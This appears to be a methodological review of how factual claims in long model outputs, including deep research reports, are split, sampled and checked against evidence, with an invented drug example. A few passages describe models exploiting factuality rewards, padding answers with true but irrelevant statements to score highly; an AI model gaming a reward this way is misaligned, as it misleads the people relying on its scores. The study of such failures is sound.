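# Verifying model claims that exceed human annotators' knowledge

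## What is being checked, and why an annotator's own knowledge runs out

Factuality annotation means picking out the statements in a text that could be true or false and recording whether evidence supports each one. Researchers use it to measure how often large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make false or unsupported claims. The statements in early datasets were mostly short facts that anyone could look up. Models now also write deep research reports, which are long, cited reports produced after searching and reading many sources. Annotators often cannot tell from their own knowledge whether a sentence in one of these reports is correct.

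### From a text to a score

Verification starts with a model's output, the text it wrote in answer to a prompt. A person or a program divides the output into claims, each a statement that someone can judge on its own. An annotator, who may be a crowdworker, a trained rater or an expert in the subject, labels each claim as supported if the evidence backs it, contradicted if the evidence opposes it, or inconclusive if the evidence does neither. A careful annotator also records a rationale, the evidence and reasoning behind the label, so that someone else can check the label. Researchers call a label a gold label when they treat it as the correct answer for scoring models or automatic checkers.

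Precision is the usual score. If an output contains T claims and annotators label S of them supported, its precision is S/T, so 24 supported claims out of 30 give 0.8. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the measure for biographies that models had written. For a response y, a list A of the facts in it and a chosen knowledge source C:

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every fact a in A

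The bracket equals 1 if C supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers.

Min and colleagues state that their formula assumes nobody can reasonably dispute whether C supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the contents of C do not conflict. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions closely enough. Research reports often do not, because specialists argue about what a paper shows, the main conclusion matters more than a date in the background section, and published studies contradict each other.

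Precision also ignores what a text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore combines precision with a recall term, min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of task. In the paper's human study, annotators compared 320 claims with Google search results and found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups into "unsupported", as many studies do. Precision on those claims is therefore 0.55 mainly because the search results were inconclusive, and very few of the "unsupported" claims were shown to be false.

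### True, supported by the source, or backed by evidence someone found

The following sentence is an invention, as are the drug, the study and the numbers in it, but medical reports contain many like it:

> In a cohort of 4,812 adults with type 2 diabetes, patients taking brenolide had a 31% lower rate of hospital admission for heart failure (Harding and Pruett, 2021), which shows that the drug prevents heart failure.

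A single sentence from a model can contain a cohort size, an effect size, a citation and a causal conclusion. For each part, an annotator could ask whether it is true, whether the cited source supports it, or whether a search turned up evidence for it. The answers can differ, though people often treat these as one question.

A claim can be true even when its citation can't be used to check it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes a report that correctly valued Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that the evaluators could not find, even in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. In another case, the model wrongly wrote that the British competition authority had closed its Amazon investigation in February 2024, when the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Overall, 10% to 20% of claims could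 not be confirmed from their citations.

SciFact, a dataset that pairs scientific claims with abstracts, contains the claim that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supports the claim, and the gold label is "true". *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) had disputed labels from SciFact re-examined, and the reviewers pointed to newer studies with longer follow-up that report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. These studies cover a broader set of outcomes, so they do not flatly refute the claim. But an annotator who read only the abstract could not have learned from it that the question was open again.

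In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) tested whether passages P support a statement s by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately did not judge whether s was true, and they left the quality of the source to other measures. Min and colleagues similarly scored facts against Wikipedia instead of against truth in general. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) also separates correctness from support, since an answer can be correct while its citations fail to support it.

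Whether an annotator finds evidence for a claim depends on the annotator as well as on whether the claim is true. In the *FActScore* study, annotators marked the statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked on the staff of *Românul* as unsupported. His Wikipedia page does not mention it, but the page about *Românul* does. Annotators can also know more than their evidence shows. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a large set of claims for checking against Wikipedia, and its guidelines use the example "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence calling her a Colombian singer does not refute this claim, because people can hold two citizenships. Annotators had to choose "not enough information", whatever they believed.

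*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares deep research reports, uses an automatic checker that gives separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The checker's instructions state that failure to open a source does not make a claim false. That instruction alone was not enough, since the paper's own audit found cases in which the checker still lowered a score because a source was inaccessible.

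If Harding and Pruett's paper exists and reports exactly the numbers in the brenolide sentence, based on hospital records, then it supports the cohort size and the effect size. It does not support "prevents", because doctors may have given the drug to patients who were healthier to begin with. The causal conclusion could still be true, and a randomised trial elsewhere may have established it. An annotator who cannot get past the journal's paywall has found no evidence for any of these claims, but that is not evidence that they are false.

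### Where knowledge gives out

Sometimes the fact is simple but few people have any reason to know it. Few cardiologists would remember that a particular cohort had 4,812 members, though anyone with the paper open can confirm it in a minute. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest, so the model erred most often about the people an annotator was least likely to have heard of.

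Even with the document on the screen, the right label can depend on a small piece of background knowledge. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, re-examined examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. In one example, the label depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. About a fifth of the examples they judged ambiguous were ambiguous because linking the document to the statement required knowledge that the document did not contain.

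With specialised research, reading the source may not be enough to check a claim. Wu and colleagues describe a report by Google's Gemini on removing alcohol from wine. The report gave operating temperatures for a machine called a spinning cone column, but the study it cited for them was about a different process, GoLo, which runs under different conditions. A reader who does not know the two technologies will probably accept the claim, because the study is also about wine.

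Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues asked a PhD-level annotator who worked on reinforcement learning for language models to check a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The annotator worked more slowly and made more mistakes, and the same happened when the fields were reversed. Annotators who had changed topics a while ago had lost touch with recent literature on their old one. Huang and colleagues give no figures for these effects, so their size is unknown. In their main study, even specialists working alone on reports in their own fields correctly labelled only 60.8% of the hidden test claims, whose answers were already known.

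The hardest claims to check are those that no single page states. Rashkin and colleagues give an easy example, the running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. A source lists three films at 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the annotator has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. Combining evidence was already common in *FEVER*, where 16.82% of claims needed more than one sentence of evidence and 12.15% drew on more than one Wikipedia page.

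Combining evidence in a research report is seldom a matter of addition. To judge whether brenolide prevents heart failure, an annotator would have to collect the trials and the other cohorts, decide which ones deserve weight and see whether they agree. Sentences that state such conclusions often carry no citation, and *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that most citation checkers skip uncited sentences. Its example is a passage on solar cells. One sentence cites a source for efficiencies above 45%. The next attributes the gain to layered semiconductor materials, and a later one predicts that solar farms will need less land. Neither has a citation, but an annotator can trace both to the earlier reference and check them against it. A fourth sentence claims that the panels will withstand a Category 4 hurricane, which an annotator cannot trace to any reference.

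### How a wrong label spreads

Researchers usually score an automatic checker by the share of claims on which its label matches the annotator's. If the annotators mislabel a fraction e of the claims, a perfect checker scores 1 − e, and a worse checker that makes the same mistakes as the annotators can score higher.

Seo and colleagues found that of 1,749 fact-checking examples, 117 (6.7%) were mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, dropped from second place to fifth, behind larger models it had seemed to outperform. The true error rate is probably higher, because they inspected by hand only the 344 examples on which a checker had disagreed with the label and given reasons that passed an automatic review. They would have missed a mistake that annotators and checkers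 shared.

Gold labels also influence the tools that replace annotators. Song and colleagues used their 320 human-labelled claims to compare several models as checkers and picked GPT-4o because it agreed best with the human labels. They then trained a cheaper, openly available checker on GPT-4o's output and used it in scoring 16 language models. A consistent bias in the original labels could have passed through all these steps. Developers also use checkers as reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers that score well. If the checker accepts a certain kind of false claim, the language model learns to make claims of that kind.

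Label errors also get copied from one dataset to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces faulty solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and wrong answer keys from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam set, into later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants. Although these are not factuality labels, errors in factuality labels could spread the same way once a dataset has a good reputation.

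### From biographies to research reports

For *FEVER*, in 2018, people wrote claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and the average claim was about nine words long. In 2023, Min and colleagues checked text written by models. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, split the biographies into individual claims and checked each one. Precision, the share of claims that were supported, ranged from 42.5% for InstructGPT to 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Those systems are long obsolete, but *VERISCORE* extended the method in 2024 to other kinds of text and to the open web.

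Huang and colleagues extended the task to deep research reports and made it harder by having annotators judge each claim against the wider scientific literature, not only the works the report cites. Among the naturally occurring claims in their test set, 27.0% were unsupported. This figure is not the error rate of a whole report, because they deliberately sampled important and risky claims.

The effort per claim has grown along with the difficulty:

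| Study | Material | Where annotators looked | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues | short claims written by people | introductions of Wikipedia pages | 2–3 minutes advised per claim |
| Min and colleagues | biographies with 26–41 facts each | English Wikipedia | $4 per biography, at $15–25 an hour |
| Seo and colleagues | disputed benchmark examples | a document supplied with each | about 4 minutes per example |
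| Huang and colleagues | 944 claims from 20 research reports | the scientific literature | over 400 expert-hours in total |

The *FActScore* rates work out to well under a minute per fact. The *DeepFact* total comes to about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds in which experts revisited their labels, and Huang and colleagues report that a single difficult claim can take hours. Han and colleagues' annotators counted about seven claims per paragraph, so a 40-paragraph report would have nearly 300. At 25 minutes each, checking them all would take a specialist about three working weeks. Huang and colleagues instead had their experts label a sample of 40 claims from each report.

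## Splitting the text into claims and choosing which to check

Before Huang and colleagues could sample 40 claims from a report, they had to define a claim, and they counted each sentence as one. Other researchers split sentences into much smaller pieces, which gives the same text a different score.

### From a sentence to claims that stand alone

Suppose the report on brenolide, the invented drug, goes on:

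> The benefit appeared within three months and was larger than with older drugs, which is encouraging news for patients.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, split text in five steps when they built JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark of claims from chatbot answers. A small language model carried out all five, using a prompt from *VeriFact* (2025), an automatic fact-checking method. On the brenolide passage the steps would go like this:

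1. Split. The first sentence yields four statements: the cohort had 4,812 adults, the adults had type 2 diabetes, patients taking brenolide had a 31% lower rate of hospital admission for heart failure, and the drug prevents heart failure. The second sentence yields three more.
2. Resolve pronouns and names. "The drug" becomes brenolide, "the cohort" becomes Harding and Pruett's cohort, and "the benefit" becomes the lower rate of admission.
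3. Restore lost time, cause and comparison. The words "which shows that" tied the conclusion to the cohort, and the first step cut them out. Putting them back produces an extra claim: the cohort result shows that brenolide prevents heart failure.
4. Add the context that a claim depends on. The 31% applies to adults with type 2 diabetes in one cohort, so the claim has to carry that information with it.
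5. Drop what nobody can verify. "Encouraging news" goes.

The fourth step is easy to overdo. The brenolide sentence leaves out which patients had the higher admission rate. They were probably the ones not taking the drug, but whoever splits the text should note the gap instead of guessing. If they add "than on placebo" to "31% lower", the annotator will check a claim that the model never made. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) found that one widely used extraction method sometimes added details that were not in the source text.

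Each citation also needs to be matched to the right facts. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), two annotators corrected lists of facts that Gemini 3 Pro had drafted, attaching each citation only to the facts it belonged to rather than to every fact in the sentence. In the brenolide sentence, the reference to Harding and Pruett comes after the effect size and before the conclusion, so it belongs to the numbers and not obviously to "prevents". The annotators' corrections took about 36 seconds per sentence, plus 48 seconds to settle differences. At that rate, a 300-sentence report would take seven hours to correct, not including the time to check the claims.

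### Atomic facts, verifiable claims and whole sentences

*FActScore* uses the smallest unit, the atomic fact, which is a short statement with one piece of information. A model splits the text into these facts without resolving pronouns. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to.

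SAFE, a system from 2024, keeps nearly the same splitting prompt but adds two steps. One rewrites each fact so that it stands alone, and the other removes facts that are irrelevant to the question. SAFE then searches Google, by default five times per fact. Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE and *FActScore* on 786 facts from biographies, which three people had checked with unrestricted internet access. SAFE agreed with the majority of the annotators on 84% of the facts and *FActScore* on 70%. SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per biography, while *FActScore* took under a minute and cost $0.02. The comparison is weak evidence about splitting, because most of *FActScore*'s disagreements with the annotators came from checking only one Wikipedia page.

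Song and colleagues objected that both systems extract everything, including statements such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. If the museum is real, the model gets credit for it several times.

*VERISCORE* therefore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing "a single event or state" with the modifiers that specify it, such as a time or place. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. It extracted about two claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies and almost none from its short stories.

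Three raters preferred *VERISCORE*'s lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. That margin somewhat overstates *VERISCORE*'s advantage. The raters had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which *VERISCORE* was designed to produce, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

Huang and colleagues kept sentences whole for *DeepFact*, because models that split sentences make mistakes and because later checkers may split them differently or not at all. A sentence is labeled contradicted if any part of it is contradicted, and inconclusive if no part is contradicted but at least one is inconclusive.

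The choice matters a good deal for the brenolide sentence. The table counts the four statements from the first step and treats any unsupported claim as a failure.

| Unit | Claims | Precision if only "prevents" lacks support | Precision if the cohort size is also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable claims with their modifiers | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0 |

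A whole report's precision also depends on whether annotators count sentences or their parts. If every sentence has four independent parts and each part is right 95% of the time, precision is 95% when annotators count parts. When they count sentences, it is about 81%, because the chance that all four parts are right is 0.95⁴. With ten parts per sentence, sentence-level precision would be about 60%.

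A model that gets one detail wrong is a little more likely to get the next one wrong, so errors are not quite independent. Zhao and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring facts in GPT-4o's biographies. If each fact depends only on the one before it, that correlation raises the 81% to about 83%. Most of the gap remains, so comparing precision figures from two studies requires checking that both used the same unit.

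Liu and colleagues store each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, with qualifiers attached to keep the context without losing the detail. For example, the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) might have qualifiers for the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. The checker gets the triple and its qualifiers together but marks which piece is wrong. Each triple and each qualifier counts as one unit, so if only the year is wrong, the example scores 2/3 instead of 0.

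On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, these scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 with their main model, compared with 0.092 when each claim had to be right as a whole. The human scores came from counting atomic facts, which gave the finer measure an advantage. Human annotators can work in a similar way without triples. Niwa and colleagues, for example, asked annotators to mark the wrong words in claims that the evidence refuted.

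### What splitting loses in expert text

Some claims are about a connection between two facts, and splitting them removes that connection. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. An annotator can confirm both the victory and the reputation without knowing whether the victory solidified the reputation.

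The same problem is more serious in the brenolide sentence. Suppose the annotator receives "brenolide prevents heart failure" as a separate claim, finds a randomised trial that shows it, and marks it supported. The numbers from the cohort are also correct, so all four statements pass. But the report drew a causal conclusion from a cohort study, which was bad reasoning, and nobody has checked that step because none of the four statements includes the words "which shows that".

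*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested how misleading a text can be when each event in it is accurate. The researchers took summaries of books and television episodes, had a model divide each summary into events, shuffled the events and had the model write a fluent story in the new order. In one example, a man is violent and the couple then break up. After the shuffle, his partner's outing with another man seems to provoke the violence, which puts the blame on the wrong person even though each event is still accurate.

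Zheng and colleagues then measured how well different methods could tell the faithful texts from the shuffled ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. *FActScore* scored 50.45%. The same language model scored 64.23% when it read each text whole, which is better but still poor. These results show that checking facts one at a time is barely better than guessing at detecting this problem. They don't show how often research reports mislead in this way, because the texts were stories written to defeat the checkers.

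A text can also mislead when each of its facts is true, if the facts are about different people or things. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found that language models mix up people who share a name and combine their lives into a single biography. *FActScore* finds support for each fact somewhere, so it scores these texts more than 10% higher than a version of the metric that keeps the people apart. A research report could similarly merge two cohorts whose papers share a first author.

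The splitting model also makes plain errors. Liu and colleagues had two language models, one of which had also done the splitting, judge whether the extracted claims followed from the original text. With a method that uses only triples, over 99% of claims did for biographies, but only 91% to 93% did for longer answers on subjects such as psychology and virology. That is a substantial error rate for a step that comes before any checking, though the judging models could also be wrong.

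People and models also differ in how finely they split text. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those. A model can also extract different claims from the same text on different runs. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that two runs of *VERISCORE* on the same responses gave identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 were not claims.

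Human annotators should all work from the same list of claims, made by splitting the text once and having a person correct the result. Otherwise, disagreements about labels get mixed up with disagreements about what the claims are.

### When splitting helps a checker

A false part of a long sentence can also be easy to miss among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes two SciFact claims about a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. The claims differ in one word, "delaying" or "causing", and have opposite gold labels. An automatic checker that read the full sentences accepted both. When each claim was split into three parts, two parts were the same in both claims, and the checker correctly rejected the third part of the false one.

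Results on larger sets of claims conflict. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers, reports a gain of 8.84% in macro-F1, which averages performance across labels. The gain came mainly from finding better evidence for partly true claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no consistent benefit across checkers of different strength. The best results in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) came from training a splitter for one particular checker.

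Stronger models do not clearly benefit from splitting. Liu and colleagues tested recent open models on the fact-checking examples that Seo and colleagues had cleaned up. The largest model scored 86.2 without splitting and 85.9 with the best splitting method. A smaller model showed a wider gap, scoring 87.6 without splitting and 83.5 with it. Part of the reason is again that errors accumulate across the parts. A checker that accepts each of four true parts 95% of the time, and rejects the whole claim if one part fails, will accept only 81% of true claims.

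In that test, however, the evidence came with the claim, so splitting could not improve the search for it. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators highlighted the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. A language model then judged the rumours. Splitting helped when each small claim came with its own highlighted sentences. When the same articles were repeated after every small claim, splitting did not help and often made the model's judgements worse. Wrong labels on the small claims also did less damage when the checker had abstained than when it had confidently chosen the wrong answer.

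Splitting a claim seems to help when its parts need different evidence, as the parts of research claims often do. For example, one paper gives the size of Harding and Pruett's cohort, while the evidence on prevention is spread over many. An annotator can search for evidence on each part, then return to the full sentence to judge whether the parts support the conclusion. This is an inference from studies of automatic checkers, which may fail differently from people.

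### Claims that are true but beside the point

Precision counts any supported claim, even an irrelevant one. Amatya and colleagues examined five training methods meant to make language models more factual. They asked one of the trained models for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. Most of the explanation was true, so the answer received a factuality reward of 0.93, although its relevance score was zero.

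When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a more general set of factual requests. These figures cover the untrained model and the training methods that still produced long answers. They are upper bounds, because the filter also removed relevant claims. On claims where the two human annotators agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

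Zhao and colleagues had dropped SAFE's relevance check because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined. Song and colleagues had complained that the check threw out verifiable claims. The disagreement is probably due largely to the models. Zhao and colleagues studied GPT-4o, while Amatya and colleagues used a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which often did not know the person in question and padded its answer. Some of Amatya and colleagues' models had also been trained with a reward that rose with the number of supported claims.

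If annotators keep every claim and record its relevance as a second label, anyone can calculate precision with or without the irrelevant claims, so an annotation project does not have to choose between the two positions.

### Which claims an expert should see

Even relevant claims are too numerous for experts to check them all. Huang and colleagues chose theirs by importance and risk. They rated importance from 5 to 1:

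- 5: a backbone claim, without which the report's main conclusion collapses
- 4: critical support for a backbone claim
- 3: standard support or useful background
- 2: minor context
- 1: irrelevant material or a fragment left over from splitting

Each level gets a share of the sample. In their example the shares are 40%, 35%, 20%, 5% and 0%, so a sample of 40 would contain 16 backbone claims, 14 of critical support, 8 of standard support, 2 of minor context and none from the fifth level. If a level has too few claims, its unused places go to the other levels.

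Risk decides which claims to take within a level. An automatic checker first goes through the report. A claim it accepts gets weight 1, and a claim it doubts gets a larger weight ρ. The chance of drawing claim j is then

Pr(j) = w_j / Σ w_k, summed over the claims at the same level

Suppose a report has 30 backbone claims, the checker doubts 6 of them, and ρ is 3. The weights add up to (24 × 1) + (6 × 3) = 42. Only a fifth of the backbone claims are doubted, but the first claim drawn has an 18/42, or 43%, chance of being one of them. Claims that the checker wrongly accepted can still be drawn, because each has a weight of 1.

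To estimate a whole report's error rate from such a sample, the project has to record each claim's chance of selection and give more weight to claims that were less likely to be selected. The estimate still leaves out any level whose claims had no chance of selection.

Niwa and colleagues rated each claim by its importance to the user's question rather than to the report's own argument. If a user asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, they label the claim that it is free "main" and the claim that the hospital may charge for treatment "sub". A remark about the colour of fire engines would be "irrelevant". Of their 1,913 claims, 25.2% were main, 65.3% were sub and 9.4% were irrelevant.

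The two ratings can differ when a report drifts from its question, because a claim may then be central to the report but useless to the person who asked. If the goal is to find out whether users get correct answers, it is better to rate claims by their importance to the question.

In JSFactCheckBench, among claims that the evidence either supported or refuted, 22% of main claims and 22% of sub claims were refuted. Main claims are still worth checking first because their errors matter more. At the reported cost of about $7.50 per claim, labelling only the main claims would have cost roughly $3,600 instead of $14,300, not counting the work of sorting the claims.

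The sorting rule has to fit the subject. *SciLens* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims against tables and figures, separates the central parts of a claim, such as numbers and comparisons, from background parts, such as explanations. Background parts pass unless the evidence contradicts them. That is reasonable when the evidence is a table, which can show that one method beats another but not why. But the rule could let "prevents heart failure" in the brenolide sentence pass as an explanation, although a doctor would act on it.

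Having a model check the main claims is risky too. Niwa and colleagues tested six language models as checkers, and all six were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones. If a project has to divide the work between experts and a model, the experts should check the main claims.

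## Searching for evidence by a fixed protocol

Suppose two experts check the main claim of the invented report, that brenolide prevents heart failure. One types the claim into Google and reads the first page of results. The other searches a medical database for trials. If they choose different labels, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the evidence or found different papers. Annotation projects therefore settle six things in advance: which sources count, what to search for first, how to refine the query, when to stop, what to record, and as of what date to judge the claim.

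### Four ways to run the search

Thorne and colleagues limited the evidence search in *FEVER*. For each claim, the annotation tool displayed the introduction of the main subject's Wikipedia page and the introductions of the pages it linked to. Annotators could add other Wikipedia pages but were advised to spend no more than two to three minutes per claim. To measure what this missed, expert annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on 1% of the claims. Judged against the experts' evidence, about 95% of the sentences that ordinary annotators had picked were valid, but they had found only 72% of the evidence. Much of what they missed was redundant, so a short search is good enough when one sentence settles the claim. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, for example, an expert added 34 sentences, mostly film credits.

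Claims in politics and news seldom have such a sentence. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Annotators turned each investigation into questions, 2.6 per claim on average, and answered them from the open web with a link for every answer. A second annotator gave a verdict after seeing only the claim, the questions and the answers. If that verdict differed from the first annotator's, new annotators repeated the work, and the claim was dropped if the verdicts still differed. About a quarter of the claims needed the second round.

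Good questions also work well as search queries. In 20 examples that Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined by hand, Google found useful evidence for 9 when they searched with the claim and with questions that a language model had written. With the annotators' questions, it would have found evidence for 16. But the annotators had read the fact-checking article first, so they knew which questions mattered. Someone checking a new claim from a language model has no such article and will probably do less well.

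Two other datasets are closer to that situation. *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAR-FACT, for which annotators checked medical claims from Twitter using PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. For JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese benchmark from October 2026, Niwa and colleagues had a program collect web pages for each claim before the annotators started.

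| Decision | Thorne and colleagues | Schlichtkrull and colleagues | Wührl and colleagues | Niwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | introductions of Wikipedia pages | open web, with unreliable sites flagged | PubMed | 1,397 approved web domains |
| Starting point | page about the main subject | links in the fact-checking article, then Google | medical terms joined with AND | keywords written by a language model |
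| Further search | any other Wikipedia page | more questions | refined queries | none |
| Stopping rule | 2–3 minutes advised | second annotator reaches the same verdict | three minutes of refinement | first page that settles the claim |
| Record | evidence sentences | questions, answers, archived pages | article, sentences, successful refined query | page, passage, time |
| Date | Wikipedia in June 2017 | before the claim appeared | day of the search | day the program collected the pages |

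### Which sources count, and as of what date

Niwa and colleagues fixed their list of approved domains before any search took place. It has four groups:

- domains that the Japanese registry gives only to verified organisations, such as ministries, universities and companies
- the sites of 73 members of the newspaper publishers' association
- the sites of companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
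- 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly on politics, incidents, disasters and elections

The last two groups were added because annotators in a pilot needed sources that the first two did not cover. For each claim, the program ran one query, took the top 30 results and kept up to ten from approved domains. Only two claims had no pages.

The argument for an allowlist is that a blocklist lets in every unreliable site that nobody has thought to list. Schlichtkrull and colleagues flagged known unreliable sites instead of using either list, and let annotators cite them because showing that a claim started on such a site is a legitimate way to check it. As a result, 85 answers in the dataset rely on a flagged source.

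An allowlist filters sources by publisher rather than by individual page, which limits its use for research claims. A list of medical journals would exclude supplement shops, but it would admit both a careful trial of brenolide and a badly designed cohort study, so the annotator would still have to judge the study.

Niwa and colleagues also excluded two fact-checking sites so that verdicts could not leak into the evidence. If an automatic checker can copy the verdict from a page, the benchmark no longer measures checking. Leaks are hard to stop. Schlichtkrull and colleagues barred annotators from citing the fact-checking article a claim came from, yet an estimated 6% of answers in one part of the dataset still came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had covered the same claim earlier. Excluding fact-checks makes sense for a benchmark, but people who only want to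 know whether a report is correct have no reason to ignore a good one. They should still never accept the report itself, or a page that reproduces it, as evidence.

Every label in JSFactCheckBench also applies as of a specific date, called its reference time. This is the day the program collected the pages, unless the claim names another date, and annotators may use only evidence available by then. The answers to 46% of the benchmark's questions can change, for instance when a company revises a policy. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also set a date limit, but they did so to exclude later reporting that would reveal the answer. Their limit is approximate because Google sometimes gets a page's publication date wrong.

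Two cutoff dates for evidence are defensible when checking a model's research report. The day the model wrote the report is fairer for scoring the model, which could not have read later studies. A reader deciding whether to rely on the report needs evidence up to today. The SciFact claim about ADHD medication, which newer studies put back in question, could get a different label depending on the cutoff. If annotators record the publication date of every piece of evidence, a project can work out the label for both dates.

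### What the first query finds

Wührl and colleagues recorded how their annotators searched as well as what they concluded. The two annotators had backgrounds in computational linguistics and no medical training, though both had labelled medical posts before. They checked 1,448 claims from 572 tweets.

A prebuilt query joined the medical terms in each claim with AND. For the claim that an H2 blocker (a drug that reduces stomach acid) treats SpO2 (a measure of oxygen in the blood), the query was "(H2 blocker) AND (SpO2)". The brenolide claim would become "(brenolide) AND (heart failure)". That query leaves out "prevents", so it can also return studies that found no benefit. The annotator read the titles and abstracts of the first five results. If these did not settle the claim, the annotator had three minutes to refine the query, not counting the time spent reading the first results.

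The annotators found evidence for 1,001 claims, 757 with the first query and 244, nearly a quarter, after refining it. Refinement produced evidence for about 35% of the 691 claims that the first query had left open, and the other 447 stayed unverifiable.

In a sample of 50 successful refinements, Wührl and colleagues counted 56 changes to the search terms:

| Change | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
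| Replace informal words | "Rona" → "corona" | 18 |
| Use a broader term | "Vit C 500mg" → "Vitamin C" | 11 |
| Spell out an abbreviation | "IBS" → "irritable bowel syndrome" | 10 |
| Use a narrower term | "delta" → "delta" AND "Covid" | 8 |
| Replace a brand name | "Tecentriq" → "Atezolizumab" | 4 |
| Add the relation between terms | "side effect of" | 2 |
| Other | | 3 |

Research reports contain less slang than tweets, so the proportions would differ. But reports contain many abbreviations and details, and an annotator may have to remove "4,812 adults with type 2 diabetes" from the search query before PubMed returns anything about brenolide.

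Before the main study, both annotators checked the same ten claims and agreed on every verdict, but they often relied on different papers. For claims that both marked supported, the average overlap in evidence was 0.29, where overlap is the number of papers both used divided by the number either used. The sample was small and included no refuted claims, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the labels are. It does show that people can reach the same verdict by different routes, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues also saw. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator might look up the country's rank in Africa and another the litres consumed per person. Counting different sources as an error would therefore penalize good work.

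A search protocol cannot fix disagreements between annotators who find the same evidence but read it differently. When Wührl and colleagues gave ten claims to larger groups, some people cited the same paper for opposite verdicts, and laypeople did this more often than people with a medical background.

### When to stop and what to write down

JSFactCheckBench annotators went through the pages in order and stopped at the first one that settled the claim. Stopping early keeps costs down. Even though a program had already done the searching, each claim took three annotators about nine minutes in total and cost about $7.50. Stopping early works well for a question such as whether ambulances are free, but it is risky for brenolide, because the first trial on the list may support the claim and a larger one further down may contradict it. For such claims, annotators should read all the candidate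 papers, or at least run one query for opposing evidence, before they stop.

Time limits could also vary by claim. Wührl and colleagues suggest lifting the limit for claims that probably have evidence, and they trained a classifier to predict this from the wording. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82 on checkable claims, but a program that called every claim checkable would score about the same, because 69% of the claims were checkable.

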